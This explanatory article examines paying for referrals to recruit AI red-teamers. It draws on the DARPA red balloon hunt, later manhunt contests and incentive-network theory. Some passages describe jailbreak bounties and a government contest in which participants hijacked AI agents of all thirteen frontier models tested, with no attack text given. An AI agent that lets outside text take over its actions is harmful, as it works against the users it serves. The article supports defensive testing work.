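# Paying for referrals to find AI red-teamers: what the DARPA balloon challenge shows about cost and coverage

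## How AI developers find outside testers, and the idea of paying for introductions

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI model to find out how it fails. Red-teamers work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and add filters that screen users' inputs and the models' answers. A jailbreak is an input, or a method of writing inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

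Developers look for jailbreaks themselves and also pay outsiders to look. One common arrangement is the bug bounty, a standing offer of money for each valid report of a flaw, which AI developers adopted from software security. An evaluator has a longer job, testing a model over a period and reporting on it. Evaluators can be people or groups, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute. The organiser is whoever runs the search and pays the rewards, whether a developer or an institute.

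An organiser can only pay people who take part. One idea for recruiting more of the right people is to pay for introductions as well as findings, as an MIT team did in 2009 when it won a race to locate ten balloons placed around the United States.

### Why developers want many different testers

A developer needs outsiders partly because it hopes to infer from their failures how well its safeguards would hold up against real attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how an imaginary developer does this. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in its intended setting.) Experts first write a set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the AI assistant to fulfil them, and the developer plots each red-teamer's hours against the number of requests fulfilled. From those curves it estimates how much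 time the safeguards would add for a real attacker, here someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and how much that would deter such people.

The argument depends heavily on the red team being better than the novices at finding jailbreaks. If the red team misses a quick one, the curves overstate the hours a jailbreak takes, and the model is less safe at release than the developer estimated. The problem gets worse after release, because many more people look for jailbreaks and some share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep searching for as long as the model is in use.

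They assume the team includes contractors, hired for their skill at getting around safeguards, and members of the public, who take part through a bug bounty. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the measured risk, while bounty participants are paid only for the requests they fulfil. Nobody on the team should hold equity in the developer, since shareholders gain when the model ships. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their peers, partly to guard against boredom. The team also needs at least the access a novice attacker would have. Its members can type any input, take the requests in any order, and use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, which they may spend on black-market jailbreaks.

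Clymer and colleagues also want the red-teamers to be diverse, so that between them they explore enough ways of evading the safeguards. They give no data for this, but an invented example shows how it could help. Suppose a model has twenty kinds of flaw, ten that only programmers can find and ten that only good negotiators can find. Each tester has a 0.3 probability of finding any given kind in their own half. Ten programmers will on average find about 97% of their half, or 49% of the total, and an eleventh would add almost nothing. Five programmers and five negotiators will on average find about 83% of the total. Real skills overlap more than this.

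Evidence from practice also suggests, but does not prove, that people outside a field's established experts can do well at its problems. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the original Arena, Gray Swan's public red-teaming platform, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, cite a study of 166 online contests for scientific problems. It found that the best ideas came from women, whom it treats as socially marginalised in science, and from people trained outside the problem's field.

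The number of attempts matters too. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser). They succeeded against all 13 frontier models tested. This result cannot separate the effect of variety from the effect of volume. CAISI also found that some families of attack carried over from one model to another, especially from well-defended models to weaker ones, so one very able red-teamer can sometimes achieve as much as many others combined.

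### Four ways of recruiting, and whom they leave out

Anyone can submit a report to an open bounty, but these programs often exclude jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public safety bounty that covers, among other things, attacks in which an outsider's text takes over a user's agent, but it does not cover jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded the same exclusion at Google.

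For jailbreaks, developers have relied more on invited lists. Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty was initially invite-only, and its 2025 successor began with the same researchers, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI recruited for its 2025 biology bounty from "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and new applicants. Vetting makes sense when a successful report may contain instructions for a weapon, but it favours people the developer already knows and people who have heard of the offer and can show experience.

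Public competitions are more open to strangers. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* set aside part of its prize pool for the first fifty newcomers to break a model. But competitions draw on people who follow them, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did.

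Members of a paid panel test models for a wage. *LLM Red Team Specialist*, a job advertisement from Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, offers $60 to $90 an hour for finding where a model "looks competent but is quietly wrong". Applicants need a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject, or equivalent experience, and at least a year in a research, security or evaluation role. They must also live in the United States, so a lawyer in Melbourne could not apply. Competitions can also lead to this kind of work. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors from among the Arena's participants (Gray Swan, 2025).

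All four routes work badly for able people who don't know of the offer and whom the organiser doesn't know. There may be many such people. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent at red-teaming without years of experience. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists low awareness as one possible reason why OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded so few reports, though its writer thinks it more likely that the models were already fairly robust. The essay suggests advertising the bounty inside the chatbot and making the private programmes easier to join. Advertising would reach many users, but the organiser would then have to sort the replies. The lawyer's friends, by contrast, may already know which of them are especially persuasive.

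### Three versions of the proposal

The proposal is to pay the person who reports a jailbreak and also everyone in the referral chain, whose introductions led to that person. For example, the organiser reaches Ana, Ana tells Ben, Ben tells Chloe, and Chloe finds the jailbreak. A rule that pays everyone along such a chain is called a recursive incentive mechanism. Liu and Miao (2016), in *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems*, credit the MIT balloon team's success to one.

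With a one-level referral reward, Ben gets something and Ana gets nothing. Employers have long used such rewards, and they already exist in red-teaming. Mercor generally pays a referrer 20% of what the recruit earns, up to a cap of four times the recruit's hourly rate, which takes 20 hours of work to reach on hourly pay alone. If several people refer the same recruit, only the first gets paid. Individual advertisements list their own maximum, which is $1,440 for the specialist job above and $340 for Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*. Ben's reward depends on the hours Chloe works, whether or not she finds anything.

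A reward shared along the whole chain pays Ana as well. The MIT team describes its version in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (2010). The organiser sets aside one sum for each find and gives the largest share to Chloe, a smaller one to Ben and a still smaller one to Ana. Duhaime and colleagues explain that a one-level reward gives people a reason to tell only those who might do the job themselves. Under the shared reward, Ana also gains by telling Ben, who may have no talent for jailbreaks but knows a lot of people. The drawback is that Chloe gets only part of the sum.

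The remaining version leaves the finder's prize as it was and adds the referral reward on top. Duhaime and colleagues studied a case of this at Climate CoLab, an MIT website that runs contests for proposals on climate change. The winner still got the full $10,000. The person who had invited the winner got $1,000, that person's own inviter $500, and so on by halves, so the extra cost could never reach $2,000 however long the chain grew. (A one-level reward can sit on top of a prize too. Mercor's appears to work that way, since its terms describe no deduction from the recruit's pay.)

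No AI developer appears to have tried paying the whole chain, in either form. When OpenAI enlarged its security bounty in November 2026, it added bonuses for high-quality reports, loyal researchers and short campaigns on new features, but *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes none for recruiting another researcher. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge also listed no referral prize, although its publicity promised entrants a better chance of winning a laptop if they invited friends. Mercor's one-level reward is the closest scheme in regular use. Most of the evidence on paying the whole chain therefore comes from other kinds of search, such as the balloon hunt and the climate contests.

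### Cost, coverage, revenue and efficiency

Two of the four measures for comparing the versions are cost and coverage. Cost is what the organiser spends on rewards to finders, rewards to introducers, and staff time for vetting people and checking reports. Coverage is the share of the existing flaws, or of the kinds of flaw, that the search finds. Nobody knows the true total for a real model, so coverage is always an estimate.

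Revenue here means the value of the findings to the organiser, minus the cost. Efficiency compares the result with the best possible one, in which every suitable person in the network hears of the offer and sets to work.

Cost, revenue, coverage and efficiency can move in different directions. In an invented example, a model has ten kinds of flaw, and learning of each is worth $50,000 to its developer. The developer offers a plain bounty of $10,000 per kind, testers find four kinds, and handling the reports costs $30,000. The total cost is $70,000, the revenue after costs is $130,000, and the coverage is 40%. If a search that reached every suitable person would have found eight kinds, the efficiency is one half.

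Now the developer adds $2,000 in referral rewards to every prize, and the cost of handling submissions rises to $40,000 because more people write in. If the newcomers find a fifth kind, the total cost rises to $100,000 and the revenue to $150,000. If they are friends of the earlier testers and know the same tricks, the search still finds four kinds, and the revenue falls to $112,000.

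## The payment rule that found ten balloons

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced the balloon hunt on 29 October 2009. It wanted to see how fast people could organise online to solve a problem spread across a whole country. Its staff would raise ten red balloons, each eight feet across, in parks around the contiguous United States at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 5 December. The first person or team to report all ten locations would win $40,000, and there was no prize for finding fewer. DARPA (2010) reports that a senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency called the task "impossible" by conventional methods. DARPA was prepared to accept answers for up to a week.

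According to MIT News' *A social network that ballooned*, the MIT team's five members, all from one laboratory, heard about the contest by e-mail on the Tuesday before it began, and their website went live that Thursday evening. On Saturday they had the locations of all ten balloons within 8 hours and 52 minutes.

### The halving rule

The team promised to give away whatever it won. It set aside $4,000 for each balloon: $2,000 for the first person to report the location, $1,000 for the person who had invited the finder, $500 for whoever had invited the inviter, and so on, with the amount halving at each further step. Anything left over would go to charity. Everyone who signed up received a personal web link to share, and anyone who joined through that link counted as its owner's recruit. The team would have owed nothing if it had lost.

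*Time Critical Social Mobilization* gives the rule in general form. Let v be the sum set aside for one find. Number the people in the referral chain from 1, the person who joined directly through the team, up to r, the finder. The person at position k then receives

v / 2^(r − k + 1)

For the finder, k equals r, so the exponent is 1 and the payment is v/2. Each step towards the start of the chain raises the exponent by one and halves the payment.

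The paper works through two chains that start with the same person. In a chain of three, the finder gets $2,000, the recruiter $1,000 and the first person $500, which leaves $500 of the $4,000 unspent. In a chain of four, the payments from finder back to first person are $2,000, $1,000, $500 and $250, which leaves $250 unspent. The first person collects $750 from the two chains.

The payments never add up to more than v, however long the chain is. The finder gets half of v, the finder's recruiter gets half of what remains, and so on, so after r payments v/2^r is left and the total paid is v(1 − 1/2^r). A chain of ten would leave $3.91 of the $4,000 unspent, and the first person in a chain of fourteen would earn 24 cents. The team could therefore make its offer without knowing how long the chains would be.

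The finder gets $2,000 whatever the length of the chain, so somebody who hears about the hunt from a friend gains nothing by ignoring the friend's link and signing up directly. (A finder could gain by inventing extra accounts to collect further shares, though the team saw no sign that anyone had.)

### Why recruiting paid

The obvious alternative was to offer the finder the whole $4,000. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, written by members of the MIT team, a rival team and DARPA staff, compares the two approaches. If only the finder is paid, everyone who hears of the offer is a competitor for it, so people have a reason to keep quiet. People outside the United States have no reason to join, since they can't see a balloon. About a third of the tweets spreading word of the MIT team came from abroad.

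A shorter chain of payments would also have weakened the incentive. Galen Pickard, a team member, told MIT News that if only the first two people in the chain earned anything, a participant would want to tell as many others as possible and then stop them from telling anyone else.

The team backed this reasoning with a proof that covers two extreme cases. In one, every recruit searches new ground, so each person has the same small probability of finding a given balloon, whoever else is looking. Suppose that probability is 1 in 10,000. A person who tells nobody can expect 20 cents from that balloon, which is a 1-in-10,000 chance of $2,000. Each friend who joins adds 10 cents, and each friend of a friend adds 5 cents. No recruit lowers anyone else's chance of finding the balloon, so the person does best by telling everyone.

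In the other case, all the recruits search the same ground. Someone is certain to find the balloon and everyone has an equal chance, so each newcomer lowers the chances of all the others. Recruiting can still pay. Suppose Fay is one of 100 people searching. If she tells nobody, she has a 1-in-100 chance of $2,000, which is worth $20. If she brings in ten friends who tell nobody else, her own chance of finding the balloon falls to 1 in 110, but she also has a 10-in-110 chance of earning $1,000 as a recruiter. Together these are worth about $109.

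To find when Fay does better by recruiting in general, let k be the number of people searching if she keeps quiet, including her, and let m be the number who would join through her, directly or through others. Let W be the sum of a half for each of her direct recruits, a quarter for each of their recruits, and so on. Measured in finder's rewards, Fay expects 1/k if she keeps quiet and (1 + W)/(k + m) if she recruits, so recruiting is better whenever k is greater than m/W.

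The condition is hardest to meet when Fay's recruits form a single line, each bringing in one more person, because distant recruits dilute her chances as much as close ones do but earn her much less. In a line, W stays below 1, so k has to be slightly larger than m. So if no person's tree (that person plus everyone who joined through them) holds more than half of all the searchers, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to recruit, meaning nobody can do better by keeping quiet while the rest recruit. If people can choose which friends to tell, the proof uses a stricter limit of a quarter. The largest tree in the real hunt held about a seventh of the recruits, well below both limits.

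The paper uses an example of five people to show that an equilibrium need not be good for the people in it. Two of them, say Dana and Eli, can each tell one friend about the hunt, and a fifth person searches but has nobody to tell. All share the same search ground. If neither Dana nor Eli tells anyone, three people search and each expects 1/3 of a finder's reward. If only Dana recruits, four people search. Dana then expects 3/8, with 1/4 from her own chance of finding the balloon and 1/8 from getting half the reward if her friend finds it, while Eli's expectation drops to 1/4. If both recruit, five people search, and Dana and Eli each expect 3/10.

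Dana does better by recruiting whether Eli recruits (3/10 against 1/4) or not (3/8 against 1/3), and the same goes for Eli. So both recruit and end up with 3/10, although both would have had 1/3 if neither had recruited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory of two people who each choose sensibly and both end up worse off. The organiser doesn't gain either, because somebody was going to find the balloon anyway. The expected payout rises from $2,000 to $2,400, because the finder may now have a recruiter who also needs paying.

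The more recruits look in new places, the more the organiser gains. The balloon hunt probably lay between the two cases, because a recruit in a new town searches new ground, while a second recruit in the same town mostly doesn't. The team argues that recruiting is also the best strategy in between, since it is best at both extremes. But in its model the team assumes that telling people takes no effort and that people join if told, an assumption that the experiment had to test.

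### Who joined

Almost 4,400 people joined in the 36 hours or so before the balloons went up. They formed 845 referral trees, each starting with a seed, a person who had joined directly through the team. The largest tree contained 602 people, and the deepest went down 14 levels. Other accounts give higher numbers for how many people joined, up to DARPA's figure of almost 5,400.

People passed the call on more often than in earlier studies. Excluding seeds who recruited nobody, 56% of participants recruited no one. That share was between 60% and 68% in nearly all the searches in an earlier experiment, where people tried to reach assigned strangers by forwarding e-mails. It was 91% in a study of online recommendations whose participants could win a lottery. The MIT team also compares its results with those of a newsletter that rewarded subscribers for recommending it to friends. The newsletter's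 largest referral tree reached 146 people in three months.

The branching factor is the average number of new people each participant recruits. It was 0.26 for the newsletter and 0.93 for balloon hunt trees with at least two people, or 0.80 for the balloon hunt when seeds who recruited nobody are included. At 0.80, a hundred seeds bring in 80 people, who bring in 64, who bring in about 51, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five people per seed, including the seed. For 845 seeds, that makes 4,225 people, close to the actual total.

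The two figures match largely because they are nearly the same fact. Everyone except the seeds had exactly one recruiter, so about 3,555 of the 4,400 people were recruits, and 3,555 divided by 4,400 is 0.81. The average number of recruits per person must be below 1 in any recruitment that has ended, so it can't show whether the process was dying out by itself. In the final version of *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, the MIT team says that it stopped because the task was complete. Sign-ups did come in two large bursts on the Friday and Saturday, whereas the newsletter's had dwindled steadily.

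Still, the team depended heavily on having many seeds. It had 845 people who came to it directly, whom DARPA's report counts as growth from four initial members. Together, the two branching factors imply that about two-thirds of the seeds recruited nobody, while the remaining 270 or so started trees that averaged 14 people. A few participants recruited very large numbers of people.

The team also found many more long-distance links between recruiters and recruits than a model of friendships on LiveJournal, a blogging site, predicted. This suggests that people made an effort to tell faraway friends, who could look where they could not. If so, the payment rule affected whom people told as well as how many, although a nationwide hunt might have had that effect under any payment rule.

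### How much the rule explains

Most of the 845 seeds must have heard of the team from somewhere other than a friend's link. Alex Pentland, who headed the laboratory, told MIT News that the team had posted its offer on heavily visited websites. The timing also helped. DARPA's contest page drew about 1,000 visitors a day until the end of November, but after a *New York Times* article it averaged 20,000 a day in the final week, when the MIT team launched its site.

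Between 50 and 100 serious teams took part, and many used no referral payments. The table compares some of the teams, using DARPA's interviews with team leaders and its final standings.

| Team | How it looked for balloons | Press and name | Balloons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Halving rule | CNN on the day; MIT's name | 10 |
| Georgia Tech Research Institute | Pledged the prize to the Red Cross; early website | National Public Radio; Georgia Tech's name | 9 |
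| Red Balloon Race | Offered money for sightings, confirmations and referrals; invitations through Facebook | MIT's name, less press | 8 |
| George Hotz | Appealed to his Twitter followers an hour before the start | Known as a hacker | 8 |
| DeciNena | Posted links under blog articles | No national press | 7 |
| iSchools | Searched Twitter and rivals' websites | Five universities' names | 6 |
| Spot Big Red | Offered money for sightings and confirmations; videos with a catchy song | No press | 1 |
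| Harvard Business School | Contacted alumni | ABC News website; Harvard's name | 0 |

These totals are a rough measure of how well the teams recruited. Hotz got four of his eight balloons by trading with other teams, and anyone could have found five correct locations on Twitter by the end of the day. The iSchools team, a group of five universities, found five of its six balloons without help from the observers it had recruited. So a team that recruited nobody could find about half the balloons, and recruiting mattered mostly for finding the rest.

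The clearest evidence in favour of the halving rule is the comparison with Georgia Tech. Both teams had well-known names and national press coverage. Georgia Tech's site was live for three weeks, including the final week when interest surged, and the team ended up with about 1,400 people. MIT had three times as many within days. Ethan Trewhitt of the Georgia Tech team explained in Communications of the ACM that it had chosen charity because paying spotters seemed unfair to loyal members who never came across a balloon. (He also noted that MIT was still "mired in the red tape" of paying out its winnings, more than two months after the hunt.)

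But Georgia Tech found nine balloons with its 1,400 people, in about the same time. It missed only the one in Katy, Texas, and the team had no record of anyone reporting it. The extra recruits may have decided the contest, since finding nine balloons earned nothing. But the difference in coverage between nine balloons and ten is small enough to be luck.

Red Balloon Race, run by two recent MIT graduates, is the closest test of what publicity added. Like the MIT team, they started in the last week, had the university's name behind them and paid for referrals, but they got much less press and found eight balloons. Two other teams show that neither a payment plan nor publicity was enough alone. Spot Big Red also offered to pay for sightings, but without press coverage it attracted few members and found one balloon. Harvard Business School had a well-known name, a large alumni network and a news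 story, but found none. Its leader admitted spending too much effort on marketing and too little on running the search.

DARPA concluded that MIT's and Georgia Tech's strategies gave them little decisive advantage over the other teams, and that "far greater media exposure" set them apart. The MIT team disagreed. It counted tweets about five teams and found that interest in Hotz and in a team of geocachers (hobbyists who hunt for hidden containers) rose sharply and then faded, while interest in MIT lasted until the end of the contest. When the mass media reported MIT's victory, the number of tweets fell. The team inferred that the incentives had mattered more than press coverage or the MIT name.

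That inference is weak because the number of tweets would have fallen under either explanation. Once the contest was over, nobody could earn anything by spreading the word, and few people had any other reason to. The steadier interest before the end is better evidence, although CNN interviewed the MIT team on the day of the hunt. DARPA's judgement is also suspect, because the officers who rated each team's strategy and publicity already knew how many balloons it had found.

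The two views can be partly reconciled. Publicity and reputation probably brought in most of the seeds, and referrals then multiplied them by about five. It is harder to tell how much of that multiplication was due to money. DARPA thought the fun of the game might have mattered as much as the prize, and it recommended a similar contest with no reward to find out. Discover's *MIT Team Uses 4,600 Informants to Win DARPA Scavenger Hunt* quotes Peter Lee, one of the organisers, as saying that the team got "a huge amount of participation from shockingly little money". That is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the rule, but less so if people joined mainly because hunting balloons was fun.

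### The Tag Challenge and other later hunts

In 2012 Rahwan and Cebrian, who had both worked on the balloon project, competed in the Tag Challenge, which the US State Department funded. Teams had a single day to find and photograph five volunteers, one each in Washington, New York, London, Stockholm and Bratislava. At eight in the morning local time the organisers released one photograph of each volunteer, who then spent twelve hours moving around the city. The prize was $5,000. Their team won by finding the volunteers in Washington, New York and Bratislava, although no one on the team was in any of the five cities. No other team found more than one volunteer.

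*Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization* (Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues, 2013) describes the winners' payment rule, which was simpler than the one for the balloons. The team offered a one-level referral reward, with $500 for a finder and $100 for the finder's recruiter. It also offered people $1 for each new member they signed up, for the first 2,000 members. If the team had found all five people and filled the 2,000 places, it would have paid out exactly $5,000. Because the team didn't use the halving rule, its win can't count as a second success for that rule.

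The reward also doesn't explain why this team beat the others. Its most serious rival, Tag Team, offered nearly the same terms: $400 to the finder, $100 to the referrer and the rest to charity. Tag Team sent large numbers of tweets to strangers and appears to have bought some 12,000 Twitter followers, but this brought it little support. The winners sent press releases and sought coverage on blogs and news sites. They had only a few dozen followers, and concluded that social networks had played no explicit role in their victory. Rahwan and colleagues reason that a person with a valuable photograph must know that a team exists, trust it to pay and expect it to win before sending it the picture. The winners announced their early finds at once, which made it easier to trust them to pay and to expect them to win. This is the winners' own explanation, but it agrees with what DARPA had said about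 the balloons.

The hunt also let researchers test whether people can aim messages at those best placed to help, because everyone knew the five target cities, whereas the balloons could have been anywhere. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted Social Mobilization in a Global Manhunt*, collected 1,263 relevant tweets about the challenge. The share that addressed a particular user rose over the last six days, and so did the share of those users who were in a target city. Big cities attract many messages anyway, so the researchers used airline routes to model how many would reach the five by chance. They estimated that about one message in three was deliberately aimed. The tweets came from people interested in the contest, whether or not a team had promised them anything, so the result shows that people can direct a search but not that payment makes them do it.

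Other hunts used the halving rule itself. *Homophily and the Speed of Social Mobilization* describes a contest for a hotel in northern England in which participants looked for five knights in British parks. The finder of a knight earned £1,000. The founders of the three largest teams also won prizes of up to £1,000, which gave people a reason to recruit even if their recruits found nothing.

Meanwhile, the researchers had become more cautious about how reliably such searches work. Live Science's *How Social Media Mobilizes Society* reports that in simulations of the balloon hunt, social media alone gave a 90% chance of finding all ten balloons, but only under ideal conditions, which Rahwan called "the perfect storm". The study, Rutherford (2013), places the hunt at the limit of what such recruitment can do. Success requires very active people with many contacts, some of them far away, because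 news otherwise circulates within tightly knit groups. Even in highly favourable conditions, a significant risk of failure remained.

*Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020), a ten-year retrospective by members of the same circle, lists the main lesson of each of ten such challenges. For three of them, including a search for defibrillators in Philadelphia, the lesson was that social media needs mass media. The retrospective also reports a simulation of recruitment spreading between American states along Facebook friendships. The best places to start were states whose residents had friends spread evenly over many other states. Alaska did best and Delaware worst. With a branching factor below 1, chains are short, so the first recruits largely determine which parts of the network the search reaches. If an AI developer used referrals to find red-teamers and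 all its first recruits were security researchers it already knew, most chains would probably end before they reached anyone very different.

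## Why people pass a call on or keep it to themselves

The MIT team paid recruiters because people who hope to win a prize have a reason not to tell rivals about it. *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) compares the problem to a raffle, where each new ticket lowers the chances of the earlier ones. The organiser wants everyone to hear about the raffle, but ticket holders would rather nobody else did. The travel company Expedia avoided this problem in its FriendTrips promotion by raising people's chances of winning as they recruited more friends.

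Keeping quiet can also slow the work down. In Bitcoin, a digital currency, people's computers compete to confirm payments, and the first to confirm one can earn a fee. Someone who learns of a payment therefore gains by not passing it on. When Babaioff and colleagues were writing, a single machine would have taken about 60 days to confirm a payment that the whole network could confirm in ten minutes.

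### A red-teamer with five able friends

Suppose Gita is a good red-teamer with five friends who are just as good. A developer offers $10,000 for the first report of a certain kind of jailbreak. Fifteen equally good people are looking for it, including Gita, and one of them is sure to find it. Her chance of winning the prize is 1 in 15, which is worth $667. If she tells her friends and they join the search, her chance falls to 1 in 20, which is worth $500, so she keeps quiet.

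Now the developer adds a referral reward of $1,000 on top of the prize. If Gita tells her friends, she gains a 5-in-20 chance of $1,000, which is worth $250. This brings her total to $750, so she does better by telling them.

To find the smallest reward that works, let P be the prize, k the number of people already searching, m the number of friends and x the referral reward. Gita gains by telling her friends if

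(P + mx) / (k + m) > P / k

which simplifies to x > P/k. The number of friends drops out. In Gita's case x must exceed $667, but if she were the only person who knew of the offer, it would have to exceed the whole $10,000. Under the halving rule x is half of P, so telling friends pays once more than two people are searching. (This is the simplest case of the MIT team's proof.)

In Babaioff and colleagues' model of Bitcoin, people similarly keep quiet when they face little competition from outside their own tree, and pass the news on when enough others already know. In their schemes, everyone in the chain above the winner gets a fraction β of the basic prize, and the number of people who must be told at the start for their proof to hold grows in proportion to 1/β. An organiser can therefore make people more willing to share by raising the referral reward or by telling more people at the start.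 By the same reasoning, a small invite-only bounty gives its participants the strongest reason to keep quiet.

Gita's friends might also be better than she is. Telling them would then lower her own chance of winning by more, but they would also be more likely to earn her the referral reward. These two effects cancel out, so the smallest reward that works is still P/k. They would not cancel out under a flat fee for each sign-up, because a strong friend would earn her no more than a weak one but would lower her chance of winning by more.

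Forming a team would not solve Gita's problem. In *A Game-Theoretic Model Motivated by the DARPA Network Challenge*, Chitnis, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2012) study teams that divide a prize equally. A larger team is more likely to win, but each member gets a smaller share, so members have a reason to keep the team small. Gita and her five friends would together have a 6-in-20 chance of winning $10,000. That gives each of them an expected $500, less than the $667 Gita can expect if she says nothing.

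### What students in Mumbai told their friends

Chiplunkar, Kelley and Lane (2024), in *Who Gets the Job?*, tested whether people hold back in this way. They created a small weekly job for students at six colleges in Mumbai. The students had 45 minutes to find and summarise articles, for 500 or 1,000 rupees (about $6 or $12). Each week for six weeks, the researchers told a random fifth of the students in each class about the job and said they could tell others. In some randomly chosen classes, these students had to compete for a place. In the others, they were sure of a place if they applied, so telling a friend did not reduce their own chance of getting one.

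Without the competition, the other students were about 5 percentage points more likely to hear of the job, an increase of 30%. The first students were less likely to tell friends with better grades than their own when they had to compete, and more likely to when they were sure of a place. Close friends were about 10 percentage points more likely than others to hear of the job with or without competition, so friendship partly offset the effect of competition.

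As a result, the employer hired weaker workers. Where the first students were sure of a place, those hired had grades 0.38 standard deviations higher on average and were 32% more likely to finish on time. Doubling the pay helped less than removing the competition. In classes with competition, it raised the grades of those hired by only 0.08 standard deviations, and removing the competition from the better-paid job raised them by another 0.35. Chiplunkar and colleagues estimate that pay would have to rise three- to sixfold to improve the hires as much as removing the competition did.

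Nobody in Mumbai earned anything for a referral, so the experiment can't show whether a referral reward would have fixed the problem. The researchers also warn that the effect could be larger or smaller in other labour markets. But the experiment suggests that a developer won't get people to name their strongest rivals just by raising its bounty. Red-teamers with a guaranteed contract are more like the students who were sure of a place, so they may be better people to ask.

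### A question passed from friend to friend

People who have no chance of winning the prize themselves can still hinder the search by keeping too much of the reward for passing the call on. Jon Kleinberg and Prabhakar Raghavan modelled this in 2005 with what they called query incentive networks. *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks* (2007), by Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, restates and extends the model.

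The model is a tree of acquaintances. The person at the top, called the root, wants the answer to a question and asks the people directly below, who can ask the people below them, and so on. For an AI developer, the answer might be a jailbreak or the name of someone who can evaluate a model. The model uses four quantities:

- n is the rarity of the answer. Each person has it with probability 1/n, independently of everyone else, so the root has to reach n people on average to find one who does.
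- b is the branching factor, here the average number of acquaintances to whom each person can pass the question.
- σ is the probability of getting an answer that the root wants to achieve.
- r is the reward that the root offers to each person it asks directly.

Passing the question down is free, but passing an answer up costs each person 1 unit. Suppose the root offers Hana 10 units for the answer. She doesn't have it, so she offers 6 units to Ivo, who does. Ivo spends 1 of his 6 units sending the answer up and keeps 5. Hana pays Ivo 6 of her 10 units, spends 1 passing the answer up and keeps 3. If several answers come back, the root chooses one, and only the people on the path to that answer get paid.

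Hana could have offered Ivo 3 units and kept 6. But if Ivo hadn't known the answer, he would have had less to offer his own acquaintances, and the question would have stopped sooner. She had to choose between a larger cut and a better chance of earning anything, without knowing exactly whom the question could reach through her. An arrangement in which each person promises the next a set sum is called a fixed-payment contract.

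### The cost of fixed payments

Kleinberg and Raghavan asked how large the reward r must be to get an answer with a given probability σ as answers become rarer (as n grows). They found that r grows like log n when b is above 2, but far faster, like a power of n, when b is between 1 and 2.

The change comes from the choice that Hana faces. Suppose she must raise her offer by Δ for the question to travel one level further. When answers are rare and the search is already several levels deep, one more level multiplies the number of people reached by about b, and with it her chance of being paid. Let M be what she would keep after the raise. Without it she would keep M + Δ, so the raise is worth making if bM is at least M + Δ, or in other words if

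M ≥ Δ / (b − 1)

The person above Hana must leave her at least this much, plus 1 unit for sending the answer up. So each new level's extra reward is the previous level's extra reward divided by b − 1, plus 1.

If b is 3, the division halves the extra reward each time, and it settles at 2 units per level. If b is 1.5, dividing by 0.5 doubles the extra reward, so each new level costs more than twice as much as the one before. Reaching 1,000 people also takes more levels when b is 1.5, about 14 compared with about 6 when b is 3.

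Arcaute and colleagues proved that the change at 2 does not depend on how acquaintances are distributed, as long as the average is the same. They also found that if everyone knows exactly one other person, the required reward grows like a factorial. If b is below 1, the network almost certainly runs out of people, so no reward is enough when the answer is very rare.

### Split contracts

Cebrián, Coviello and colleagues (2012), in *Finding red balloons with split contracts*, analysed a payment rule modelled on the MIT team's. As Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks*, the root sets the reward for the person with the answer, and everyone else on the path gets a fraction of what the next person down gets. Under this rule, the change at b = 2 disappears, and the cost of achieving a given chance of success grows like log n for any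 b above 1.

Both rules become expensive if the root wants near-certain success, with a failure chance of only about 1/n, not counting any chance that the network itself runs out of people. The cost then grows as a power of n, whatever the value of b. With fixed payments, Hana's choice again shows why. If one more level raises the chance of an answer from 90% to 99%, her chance of being paid becomes only 1.1 times as high, so she will raise her offer only if she would still keep at least ten times the amount of the raise.

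The table shows orders of growth, not sums of money. It uses the natural logarithm for log n. It uses the square root of n as an example of a power because the theorems don't give one exact power for all networks. Each cell gives the value for n = 1,000 and then for n = 1,000,000.

| Chance of success wanted | Branching factor | Fixed payments | Split contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant chance | Above 2 | 7, then 14 | 7, then 14 |
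| A constant chance | Between 1 and 2 | 32, then 1,000 | 7, then 14 |
| Near-certain | Any above 1 | 32, then 1,000 | 32, then 1,000 |

When the answer becomes a thousand times rarer, log n only doubles, while the square root of n grows about 32-fold. A developer that wants a reasonable chance of finding a rare jailbreak is in the first two rows, but one that wants to be almost sure it has missed nothing is in the third. (Chen and colleagues propose a different rule, which pays mainly the finder and the finder's direct recruiter, partly to avoid that cost.)

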